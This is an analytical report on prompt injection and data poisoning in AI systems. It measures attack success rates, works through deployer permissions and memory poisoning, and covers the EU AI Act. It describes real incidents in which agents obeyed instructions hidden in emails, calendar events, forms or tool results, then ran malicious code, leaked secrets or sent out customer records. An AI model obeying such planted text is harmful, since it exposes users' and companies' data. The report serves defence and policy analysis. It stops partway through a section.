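Applications make this worse by joining the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request and the material for the task into one sequence of tokens. The model predicts what comes next from all of it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model processes it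 as the same kind of text as the recruiter's instruction.

Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database can never run that text. David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way because they don't distinguish internally between data and instructions. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully remove prompt injection. His argument rests on how current models work, so a future design that kept data and instructions apart could overturn it. For now, he advises organisations to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to distrust products that claim to stop them.

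For now, developers can teach the model to rank its sources. They train it on conversations in which a document contains an instruction that conflicts with what the deployer or user asked for, and reward answers that ignore that instruction. With enough examples, the model learns to put the deployer's standing instructions first and the user's requests next, and to give text in emails and web pages no authority of its own. Developers and deployers can also mark which parts of the sequence are data, or run a separate detector. David C describes all of these as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. Because the ranking is a learned tendency, it makes attacks fail more often but doesn't rule any out.

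Ranking is also difficult because users often want a model to act on what it reads. A user who asks an assistant to work through a to-do list wants it to follow the list's instructions, while a user who asks for a summary of the same list does not. The model has to infer from the request how much authority to give the document, and an attacker can write text that makes the wrong inference seem natural.

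### How often prompt injection works

The largest recent measurement comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The models were acting as agents that could use tools, edit code or operate a computer screen. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controlled the text of a marketing message in the inbox. The attacker tried to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

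In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Seven scenarios checked only the action, and two checked only what the model told the user. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of about 19,600 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, plus Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. Text-only models skipped the attacks that needed a screen.

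| Model | Success rate in the competition | Success rate of the collected attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 (with reasoning) | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not in the competition | 16% |

The second column of rates is higher because every attack in the collection had already worked on at least one model. The gap between the models suggests that training makes a large difference. General ability explains little of the gap. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between the models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge and their resistance to attack.

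Several features of the competition raised or lowered the rates. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote an attack and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a stranger sending an email would have to guess. But they had only one turn to succeed, and an attack had to be hidden to count, which excluded many that did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in between 1% and 3%. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made them more vulnerable, since Kimi K2 resisted the collected attacks slightly better with reasoning on.

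The scenarios simulated real products, whose deployers may add their own safeguards. The models were current in late 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. The test was also not fully independent, because developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon helped design the scenarios, and staff of the first three co-wrote the paper. However, the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes deliberate favouritism towards a sponsor's model unlikely.

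A low attack success rate at one time is also weak evidence that the rate will stay low. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt to a defence have easily broken even defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

### Why a low rate is not enough

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

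$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a success rate of 1%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.5%, the lowest rate in the competition, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 1,000, and sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Some tasks are much safer than others, and an average doesn't show this. In 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, participants never broke Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose half of an assistant's tasks are completely safe and attacks on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but an attacker who picks a task at random and tries it 100 times has a 43% chance of success, compared with 63% if every task had a 1% failure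 rate. An attacker who knows which tasks are weak has an 87% chance.

Attackers also learn from failure and from each other. One template, with only small changes of wording, worked in 21 scenarios and against 9 models. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so attackers kept finding weaknesses throughout the competition. A developer that cuts the success rate from 1% to 0.1% still helps, because an attacker then needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. If someone is watching, those extra attempts give them more chances to notice the attack.

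### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer that hosts its own model can filter incoming text, log what the model does and look for repeated failures. David C expects most attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed attempts to use a tool can be an early warning. The developer can also see attempts spread over many customers, each of whom might receive a single odd email and dismiss it. It can inspect the model's raw reasoning, which Dziemian and colleagues say the leading providers typically do not show to users. When it finds a weakness, it can change the filter or replace the model for everyone at once.

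This is a lot of control, but a developer that hosts its model and sees nearly every input is still less able to refuse bad inputs than bad training data. It knows less about the inputs. For example, it may see an instruction to forward an invoice without knowing whether the customer's staff forward invoices every day. It must also decide within seconds whether to refuse an input, whereas it can leave out any training document it doubts. Filters that look for known phrases are weak because, as David C notes, an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

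Once other people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't filter their inputs, see the attacks or replace their copies. Attackers can also use the parameters to calculate damaging inputs directly, as PGD does, and practise attacks for as long as they like without anyone noticing.

After the competition, Gray Swan AI gave the participating laboratories the attacks that had worked on their own models. The organisers also published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but not on any closed model. Alibaba can train a new version against them, but anyone who keeps running the old one stays exposed unless they add protection themselves.

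The deployer of an open-weight model can do much of the host's work. Because the deployer has the parameters, it can read the model's reasoning, monitor its internal activity, install filters and keep logs. A bank with a security team may do this well, but many smaller deployers won't.

Open weights do not explain all the differences in the test results. The open-weight models were generally easier to attack than the Claude and GPT models, but the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was hosted. Practising on an open-weight model also did not always help against a hosted one. Successful attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 when rerun, while the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. The developer's training seems to affect how well a model resists a given attack more than hosting does, though hosting matters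 more to what anyone can do once an attack works.

### What to ask of a developer

No developer knows how to build a model that withstands every input, so developers can't fairly be asked for one, but they can be asked to test their models against people trying to break them and to publish the results in a form others can use. For an image model, this means stating which changes to the images the test allowed and giving an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison, as Bunzel recommends. For a language model, it means reporting the number of attempts, what the attackers knew, which safeguards were on and how the attack success rate varied between tasks. An overall rate of 1% is of little use to a deployer whose task might have a much higher rate.

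The developer should also say plainly what the model can't do safely. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The deployer should make that decision because it knows what harm a failure would do. Vassilev and colleagues likewise decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends so heavily on the use. But the deployer can only decide well if the developer is honest about the model's weaknesses, including those that its latest training reduced but did not remove.

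The third thing to ask of developers is updates, and their duty should depend on how they released the model. The fall from 45% to 16% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro shows how much a new version can improve. It is fair to expect a developer that hosts its model to fix serious weaknesses itself and test again afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and warn people who use the old one, but those users have to install it.

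## What deployers control once a system is running

A deployer usually can't change the model's parameters, so it can do little to make the model harder to fool. But the deployer chooses what the system reads and is allowed to do, so it has much more control over the damage a fooled model can do.

### The path of an input

In one type of inspection system, a camera checks parts on a production line. Light from each part reaches the camera's sensor, which turns it into numbers. A network carries the numbers to a computer, where software crops and rescales the image (preprocessing). The model labels each part sound or faulty, and a mechanical arm removes the faulty ones. An email assistant works in much the same way. A mail server receives the message, software adds its text to the model's input, the model selects an action, and a tool carries it out.

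In *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, Gupta and Dasgupta (2021) assigned each point of attack along this path to a profession. They left out data poisoning, which happens before deployment.

| Where the attacker acts | Example | Defence | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene in front of the system | An altered stop sign | Preprocessing that removes the alteration | Software developers |
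| Sensor or upload device | A sticker on a camera lens | Testing and reliability checks | Operations engineers |
| Network connection | Data changed on its way to the model | Network defence, cryptography | Network and IT security staff |
| Computer running the model | An intruder on the server | Intrusion detection, access control | Network and IT security staff |
| The model | A backdoor added before installation | Formal methods (mathematical checks) | Data scientists |
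| Repeated queries | Test inputs that map the model's decisions | A model that keeps changing | Data scientists and network staff |

Much of this is ordinary computer security. As Gupta and Dasgupta point out, an intruder who controls the network or the server has little need to alter an image subtly, because he can replace the input or the answer. They also thought that faint changes to physical objects would mostly fail outdoors, and concluded that input attacks did not yet justify much spending beyond standard security. That was reasonable for images in 2021. Prompt injection has since weakened the argument, because the words of a malicious email arrive intact, even over an encrypted connection.

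Gupta and Dasgupta's table is also incomplete for a system that acts through tools, because it has no row for permissions and no profession that sets them. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that turns the model's output into commands, file reads and network requests. The harness holds the permissions and the rules for approving actions.

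Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, tested agents that read proposed changes to a software project before any person does. In Anthropic's own project, the agent ran commands from a stranger's bug report and published the output, which contained secrets. The harness allowed the commands because they looked safe and published the output by default. Meged argued that the leak came from the combination of these two decisions, neither of which was wrong alone.

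The table also lacks a row for memory. The security company Radware found that an attacker could plant a lasting instruction in ChatGPT's memory, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Every profession in the table works for the organisations that build or run the system, and none looks after the places its inputs come from, such as the street or the web page.

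### Inputs, permissions and recovery

A deployer can most reliably keep out a bad input by not connecting its source. If it needs the source, it can limit who may write to it. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a common arrangement in which a gateway checks the caller's authorisation before a request reaches the chatbot. The check identifies the person who sent the request but not the origin of every text the chatbot reads, since an authorised employee may ask it to read a stranger's letter.

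Validation means checking that an input has the expected form. A telephone number field can reject anything that isn't a telephone number, but a comments field has to accept ordinary sentences, including malicious ones. For comments, a deployer can use a detector such as Salesforce's, which estimates, before the model receives a prompt, the probability that it is an injection.

A filter only helps with text that passes through it. HKU SPACE's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents* explains that on AWS's Bedrock service, which hosts models from several developers, deployers have to tag outside content as user input so that the filter examines it. Rein Security, which tested an unnamed retailer's shopping assistant in March 2026, found that the main chat box had stronger filtering than the search field. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage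 Exploit Chain*, Rein also objected that filters on prompts and replies don't check the tool calls in between.

Permissions limit what the system can do with an input that gets through. Researchers at the security company Tenable built a booking agent with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and gave it a tool that they expected to retrieve one reservation at a time. When they asked for reservations 23 to 25, without using any trick, the agent returned other customers' credit card details. A check outside the model that tied each lookup to the logged-in customer would have blocked the request, whatever its wording.

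Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. Security specialists use the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Under the related "rule of two", an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three similar powers. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel, who works with the software security organisation OWASP, recommended limiting what a manipulated agent can do. This is difficult because many useful jobs need all three powers. An assistant that answers customers, for example, has to read their messages, look up their records and reply. Even an agent that can't send data out can corrupt any records it can edit.

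The deployer's last means of control is to notice and reverse errors. It can log every action and raise an alarm when, say, an agent that normally opens one customer record opens 500. But an alarm that doesn't stop the action may come too late. In an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the company's safety mechanisms flagged suspicious behaviour but didn't stop the data from getting out, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Some attacks may not show up at all. Meged said that his last attacks on Anthropic's agent made no connection to an attacker and left no logs.

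A company can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't recall one it has emailed to a stranger, so it makes sense to require approval before irreversible actions and rely more on monitoring for the rest. The deployer also needs a fallback, such as staff who can inspect parts by hand while an inspection camera is off. According to *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS expects its customers to handle their own side of any incident.

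### An assistant that reads email and sends files

In Radware's attack on ChatGPT, an attacker sent an email to a user who had connected ChatGPT to a Gmail account. The email hid instructions in white text on a white background or in a font of size zero. When the user asked ChatGPT about the inbox, it could follow the instructions and send data out before the user had seen the email. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025.

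Suppose a company has an assistant that reads outside email and can send files. It receives $n = 1{,}000$ malicious emails a year, and the model tries to obey a share $p = 1\%$ of them by sending a file. A share $q$ of those attempts gets past the controls around the model. The expected number of files sent wrongly in a year is then

$$n \times p \times q$$

When the assistant has full permissions, nothing stops an attempt, so $q = 1$ and ten files go out. Next, the company restricts the assistant to a list of approved recipients. If one attempt in ten is addressed to somebody on the list, $q$ falls to 0.1. Finally, the company has the user approve every file, and the user catches half of the remaining bad requests. These figures are invented for illustration.

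| Permissions | Attempts by the model | Files sent wrongly | Worst result of one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any file to any recipient | 10 | 10 | A stranger gets the most sensitive file the assistant can open |
| Approved recipients only | 10 | 1 | The same file goes to an approved contact, whose account an attacker may control |
| Approved recipients, and the user approves each file | 10 | 0.5 | As above, if the user approves it |

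The model is equally easy to fool in all three cases. A test that counts its attempts to send a file would give an attack success rate of 1% every time, while a test that counts files sent would give 1%, 0.1% and 0.05%. A deployer that looks only at the rate of attempts would not see the benefit of its precautions. Letting the assistant open only one project folder could further reduce the possible harm to the company without changing either rate.

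Requiring user approval helps less than it seems to. If the assistant sends 20 legitimate files each working day, the user has to approve about 5,000 a year, and with the recipient list in place, only one request a year is malicious. Assuming that the user catches half of malicious requests may therefore be optimistic. The company could instead require approval only for recipients who are not on the list. The user would see fewer requests and more easily notice a stranger's address, but a malicious request to send a file to an approved contact would go through without review.

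The deployer also has to secure every channel through which data can leave the system. *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (Thacker, 2025) describes an assistant that summarises email and can open web pages. An attacker sends a message instructing it to open an address on the attacker's site and include the summary in that address. Restricting whom the assistant can email does not prevent this. Thacker considers it safest to forbid web requests, and next safest to have the user approve each one. A weaker but increasingly common fix is to let the model open only addresses that the user supplied.

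Lists of trusted destinations need upkeep as well. Noma Security showed in 2025 that attackers could extract customer data from Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. As part of the fix, Salesforce had to re-secure an expired domain that attackers could have exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

None of these restrictions stops an attack in which nothing leaves the company, such as the one in the Gray Swan competition that concealed a contract deadline. The user's best protection against such an attack is to keep checking the inbox themselves.

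### How many strangers can write to the system

The deployer's power over inputs shrinks as more strangers gain the ability to write them.

| Setting | Who can write to the input | What the deployer can do about them |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosed factory camera | Staff, visitors and suppliers of parts | Control entry, fix the lighting, check deliveries |
| Hospital scanner | Staff, patients and other hospitals that send images | Supervise scans, protect the network, have a doctor read the images |
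| Public chatbot | Anyone, usually in their own conversation | Limit requests, filter text, withhold private data |
| Agent browsing the web | Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment | Restrict sites and actions |

Locked doors provide much of the factory's protection. An attacker has to enter the building, tamper with a delivery or recruit an employee, and the company already guards against all three for other reasons. A hospital has nearly as much control over its inputs when its own staff make the scans, but it can't supervise how another hospital made or stored an image. A doctor who also reads the image gives the hospital a fallback, provided that the doctor doesn't simply accept the model's answer.

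Anybody can type into a public chatbot, but someone who manipulates it usually affects only their own conversation. They gain little if the chatbot can access only the shop's opening hours and prices. The danger grows quickly once the deployer connects the chatbot to customer records, as in Tenable's test, or lets it fetch outside pages, as the retailer did.

An agent that browses the web is the most exposed. An attacker can write one page and wait for agents to visit it, and the users who send them there have done nothing unusual. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI has said prompt injection against browsers such as its own ChatGPT Atlas may never be fully solved. A deployer can restrict the agent to a list of sites, but this makes the agent much less useful, and strangers may still be able to post comments on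 the listed sites.

Deployers can also misjudge which setting they are in. A sales agent that only employees can use may still take in text from outsiders, because many companies have a public form that copies an enquirer's words into the customer database, where the agent later reads them. Zenity Labs used such a form in "SalesBleed", an attack on Agentforce that it disclosed in September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports that the attack worked without the attacker logging in or the victim clicking on anything. Nearly half of the respondents in Grosse and colleagues' survey said that outsiders had no access to their model's inputs, an answer that a company with a public form could easily get wrong.

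### Where the deployer depends on the developer

The deployer of a hosted model can't examine the model's internal activity, so it can't tell whether an attack failed by a wide margin or a narrow one. It also depends on what the developer chooses to disclose. OpenAI did not explain how it had fixed the vulnerability behind Radware's attack, and Microsoft repaired Copilot Studio internally, so customers didn't have to do anything. This is convenient, especially for customers who would never have installed an update, but it leaves all customers unable to judge whether a slightly different attack would still work.

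Even the deployer's own restrictions may depend on the developer's code. Meged tested Google's Gemini CLI, a tool that lets a model run commands, in the configuration Google recommends for untrusted input. He found that the tool did not enforce one of the deployer's restrictions when it ran commands. In its advisory, Google rated the problem 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. A deployer that had followed Google's instructions could have discovered the problem only by attacking its own system.

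A host can replace a model or change its filters without announcing it, which leaves the deployer's test results out of date. The deployer can repeat a fixed set of tests regularly, or stay on one version if the host allows it. But an old version lacks the developer's latest defences.

Securing a running system takes staff that small firms do not have. A dental practice with a booking assistant will not hire someone to test the assistant with attacks every month. Large firms have security teams, but the people who build their agents may not be programmers. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) cites Microsoft's figure that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents built with tools that need little or no code. These deployers will probably keep most default settings, so whoever chooses the defaults has much of the deployer's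 control in practice.

### Disputes over whose job it is

AWS secures its data centres and the Bedrock service, but responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer", according to AWS's *Prompt injection security*. AWS compares this to its databases, where it supplies a secure engine and customers prevent SQL injection in their own applications. It tells customers to validate inputs, grant as few permissions as possible, test regularly and keep software up to date. It also offers them filters and refers them to the model developer's documentation for guidance on particular models.

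The comparison with SQL injection is only partly right because, as David C argued, language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that prevent it. AWS's list includes these queries and the removal of special characters, neither of which stops an instruction in plain English. A customer can fairly be held responsible for limiting the damage, since it sets the permissions, but neither the customer nor AWS can prevent the attack.

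Google took a similar position on its Gemini assistant in October 2025. A researcher had shown that attackers could hide instructions in emails or calendar invitations, and that Gemini would read them when asked for a summary. Google called this social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people rather than software, and declined to fix it, according to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025). That left users responsible for protecting themselves. The case for this is weak, because users can't guard against text they can't see, while Google can remove hidden characters before Gemini reads them.

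The dispute between Anthropic and LayerX, a browser security company, is harder to judge. In February 2026, LayerX reported a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that let Anthropic's Claude use programs on a person's computer. The researchers asked Claude to check their latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to run malicious code, and Claude ran it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score and said it affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 users.

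Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", because the victim would have had to install the tools deliberately and allow them to run without asking permission. Geordie AI, which sells AI governance tools, supports part of this reply, noting that Claude Desktop, as installed, can't execute code. Roy Paz of LayerX countered that AI tools need deep access to be useful, and that their makers then disclaim responsibility for the result. He had also tested products from Perplexity, OpenAI and Microsoft, and said they asked permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction.

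Outside experts disagreed about the vulnerability reported in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026). Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, said that agents exist to chain actions together and that businesses should control which extensions their staff install. Rock Lambros, who runs a security firm, answered that Anthropic had already built a sandbox (a restricted space for running programs) for its coding tool and then shipped the extensions without one.

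Anthropic has a fair point about the user's choice, and an employer can ban the extensions. But someone who installs a calendar reader and a code runner may not realise that a calendar entry can now trigger the code runner. Anthropic was better placed to foresee that and put a barrier between them.

Salesforce changed its position when it faced a similar complaint. In April 2026, Capsule Security showed that a stranger's entry in a public form could make an Agentforce agent email out customer records in bulk. Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the way the data got out "configuration-specific", and said customers could turn on human approval. Capsule objected that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and that the real fault was insecure defaults. Microsoft patched a comparable flaw in Copilot Studio.

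According to Claw Times, Salesforce later said it had fixed the specific scenario and now required human confirmation by default before agents act by email. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, which may predate that change, describes approval for sending email as a setting that operators must turn on for each action, so customers may want to check their own settings.

Requiring approval for emails would not have stopped SalesBleed, which sent data out through DNS lookups and so bypassed Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses. Zenity reported it in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August. In the meantime, a customer could have disconnected the form or cut the agent's access to data, but only Salesforce could fix the filter.

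## When runtime inputs become training data and deployers become developers

Whether something is training data or a runtime input depends on how a system uses it. A web page that an assistant reads today may be in a developer's training set next year, and the party best placed to deal with it then changes from the deployer to the developer.

Suppose a stranger edits a page about accounting software on a public wiki. He adds a false claim that the software's maker has new bank details, and an instruction for AI assistants to send copies of invoices to his address. The edit can reach an AI system by four routes.

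| Route | Who could notice | Who could remove it | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer collects the page for pretraining | The wiki's volunteers before the crawl; the developer after it, though its filters miss a lot | The developer, by dropping the page and retraining | Until a clean model replaces this one, though later training may weaken it |
| A retrieval system fetches the page | The volunteers; the deployer, if it logs what the system fetches; a user who checks the source | The volunteers, on the live page; the deployer, in any copy it keeps | Until someone corrects the page and every stored copy |
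| An agent saves the text in its memory | The deployer or user, if they can read the memory | The same people, if they find every copy | Across later sessions, often fading as the memory fills |
| The text enters logs that a company uses for fine-tuning | Whoever prepares the fine-tuning data | The same party, by deleting the examples and fine-tuning again from an earlier model | As long as anyone uses that model or one built on it |

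This edit would probably fail if it had to work through pretraining. The rates Graf and colleagues measured imply that a planted comment would reach the training set from only about 4% of pages with a comment section. One page is also far fewer than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor.

One planted page can be enough to mislead a retrieval system, which gives a model documents from outside its training data. The software typically cuts documents into short chunks, finds those most similar to the user's question, reorders them with a second model (reranking) and puts the best few in the prompt. *DenialRAG* (2026) treats a single planted passage as the realistic threat, since an attacker may be able to edit one public paragraph or one entry in a company's knowledge base but not several together. The passage in its attack names the correct answer, rejects it and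 gives a reason for preferring the attacker's, so it reads like a correction to a user who checks the source.

A poisoned passage still has to get through chunking and reranking. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that these two steps severely weakened existing attacks, but that an attack designed to get past them did much better. Deployers therefore shouldn't rely on these steps as a defence.

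A volunteer can end the attack for everyone with one revert if the assistant fetches the live wiki page. But if the deployer searches its own stored copy, the false bank details stay there until the deployer refreshes it, and the volunteers can't know that the copy exists.

### What an agent remembers

An agent that works for someone over weeks needs a memory because the model starts each session without the previous conversation. Memory software saves facts and preferences after a session and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. If the software saves the wiki's instruction as a request from the user, the agent may send the attacker a copy of every later invoice, even after a volunteer has corrected the page.

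*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It arranged office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 155 sequences and tested five open-source memory systems. The attacker's only action was to add text to the result of one tool call. Each task began with an empty conversation, so the planted text could affect later tasks only through memory.

The table gives results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna for the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work. "Affected" means the agent did what the attacker wanted. The optimised text is an attack that a second model repeatedly rewrote to suit each memory system.

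| Memory system | Later tasks affected, ordinary text | Later tasks affected, optimised text | Sequences affected at least once, optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Much of the difference arises after the text is in memory. Graphiti saved at least part of the ordinary text in 98% of sequences but returned it in only a third of later tasks, because it searches short statements about relationships rather than the full record. A-MEM searches its notes on whole sessions and returned the text in 90%. Whoever picks the memory software is therefore making a security decision, possibly without realising it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving aggressively exposes agents to more poisoning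 but also helps them with long tasks, which agents with more cautious software may handle less well.

Testing only the first session can miss the danger. With the optimised text, the agent using Graphiti obeyed the attacker in 4.3% of sessions where it first read the text, but in 9.3% of later tasks. With Mem0, the figures were 9.7% and 21.0%.

A deployer that deleted only the original poisoned entry would often leave the attack running, because agents copy the poison. An agent that obeys the instruction may save a record of having done so, and that record can prompt it to obey again. In A-MEM, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved the optimised poison retrieved at least one such copy.

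The effect tends to fade. In sequences of up to 60 sessions that mixed different kinds of work, four of the systems became less likely to obey over time. More than 30 sessions later, Letta's rate was still about 15%, probably because it always keeps a core section of memory in view. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memories with about 48 harmless conversations, the poison affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. An established user's memory is more like these prefilled ones, so the table may overstate the risk to that user. But even at Memora's 5.3%, 45% of sequences went wrong at least once.

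Some earlier results should be discounted more heavily. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that a well-known attack, reported to plant its text over 95% of the time, was tested mostly under idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that another attack needed the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent. Yang and colleagues' attack needed only one exposure.

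### Learning from users and from the road

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known example of a system corrupted by the people talking to it. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Some users had told Tay to repeat their words, so not all of the messages were learned.

Developers now usually collect users' ratings and train a new version periodically, which gives them time to inspect the data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a malicious user could still poison the model. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and rate answers but could not write the answers. The attacker asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gave a thumbs-up whenever it chose the false one. The researchers mixed 200 of these poisoned examples with 1,800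 ordinary ones and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture.

Before the attack, the model picked a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it picked the claim in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question in his prompts. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Adding ordinary feedback barely helped, since 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a 73% rate. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer could not have detected the attack by monitoring that score.

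Open questions gave a more mixed result. When asked to write code, the model left out a standard security check on web connections in 60% of its answers. When asked about the invented animal or the news, it mostly answered from what it had learned before. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it repeated the falsehood only 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to teach it a new claim. A second training method gave much lower figures, 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions, although the researchers describe the effect as comparable. The experiments used small open-weight models in a simulation, and commercial developers may screen ratings in ways that outsiders can't test.

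A deployer that fine-tunes a model on its own logs takes on the developer's job of securing that data. In the wiki example, the assistant might give the false bank details to a user who believes them and clicks the thumbs-up. The log then contains an approved example of the false claim, with no sign that it came from a wiki. Unlike a developer that crawls the web, the deployer may have few enough examples to check by hand. At two minutes each, one person could read 2,000 in less than two working weeks. But that person would still have to know the right bank details, or spot one missing security check in a page of working code.

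Vehicle fleets create the same loop with images. Some carmakers, including Tesla, train later versions of their driving software on footage from customers' cars. A clip of a stop sign with tape on it is a runtime input when the car passes the sign, and becomes training data when the carmaker adds it to its collection. If a person labels the sign correctly, the clip may teach the next version to ignore the tape, but if a program labels it from the car's own misreading, the carmaker trains the next version to repeat the mistake.

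A carmaker has more control over this loop than a chatbot company has over ratings, because the carmaker chooses the clips and passers-by can't label them. But it can't keep all the footage, and it will probably choose clips where something odd happened, such as a driver braking when the software did not. If the software misreads a sign with high confidence on an empty street, the carmaker may have no reason to review the footage.

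### When the law treats a deployer as a provider

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, its term for the developer. The heaviest apply to high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment and education and some safety components of regulated products. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an official text that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, gives three ways in which a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system:

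- It puts its own name or trademark on the system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk. The Act defines this roughly as a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

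The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for safety components, while motor vehicles fall largely under their own legislation.

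General-purpose models have separate rules. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose that this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). As an indication of such a change, they use computing power. The modifier becomes a provider if its training used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model:

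$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

A company that modifies a model but can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other. A company that exceeds it with an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and data. If the model has systemic risk, the company also takes on the additional duties, including risk assessment and cybersecurity.

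The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently be enough to make a company a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit, since most companies can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. Neither document is legally binding.

### Whether the rules follow control

Hillel and colleagues' experiment shows how far apart computing power and security can be. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at 6 operations per parameter per token:

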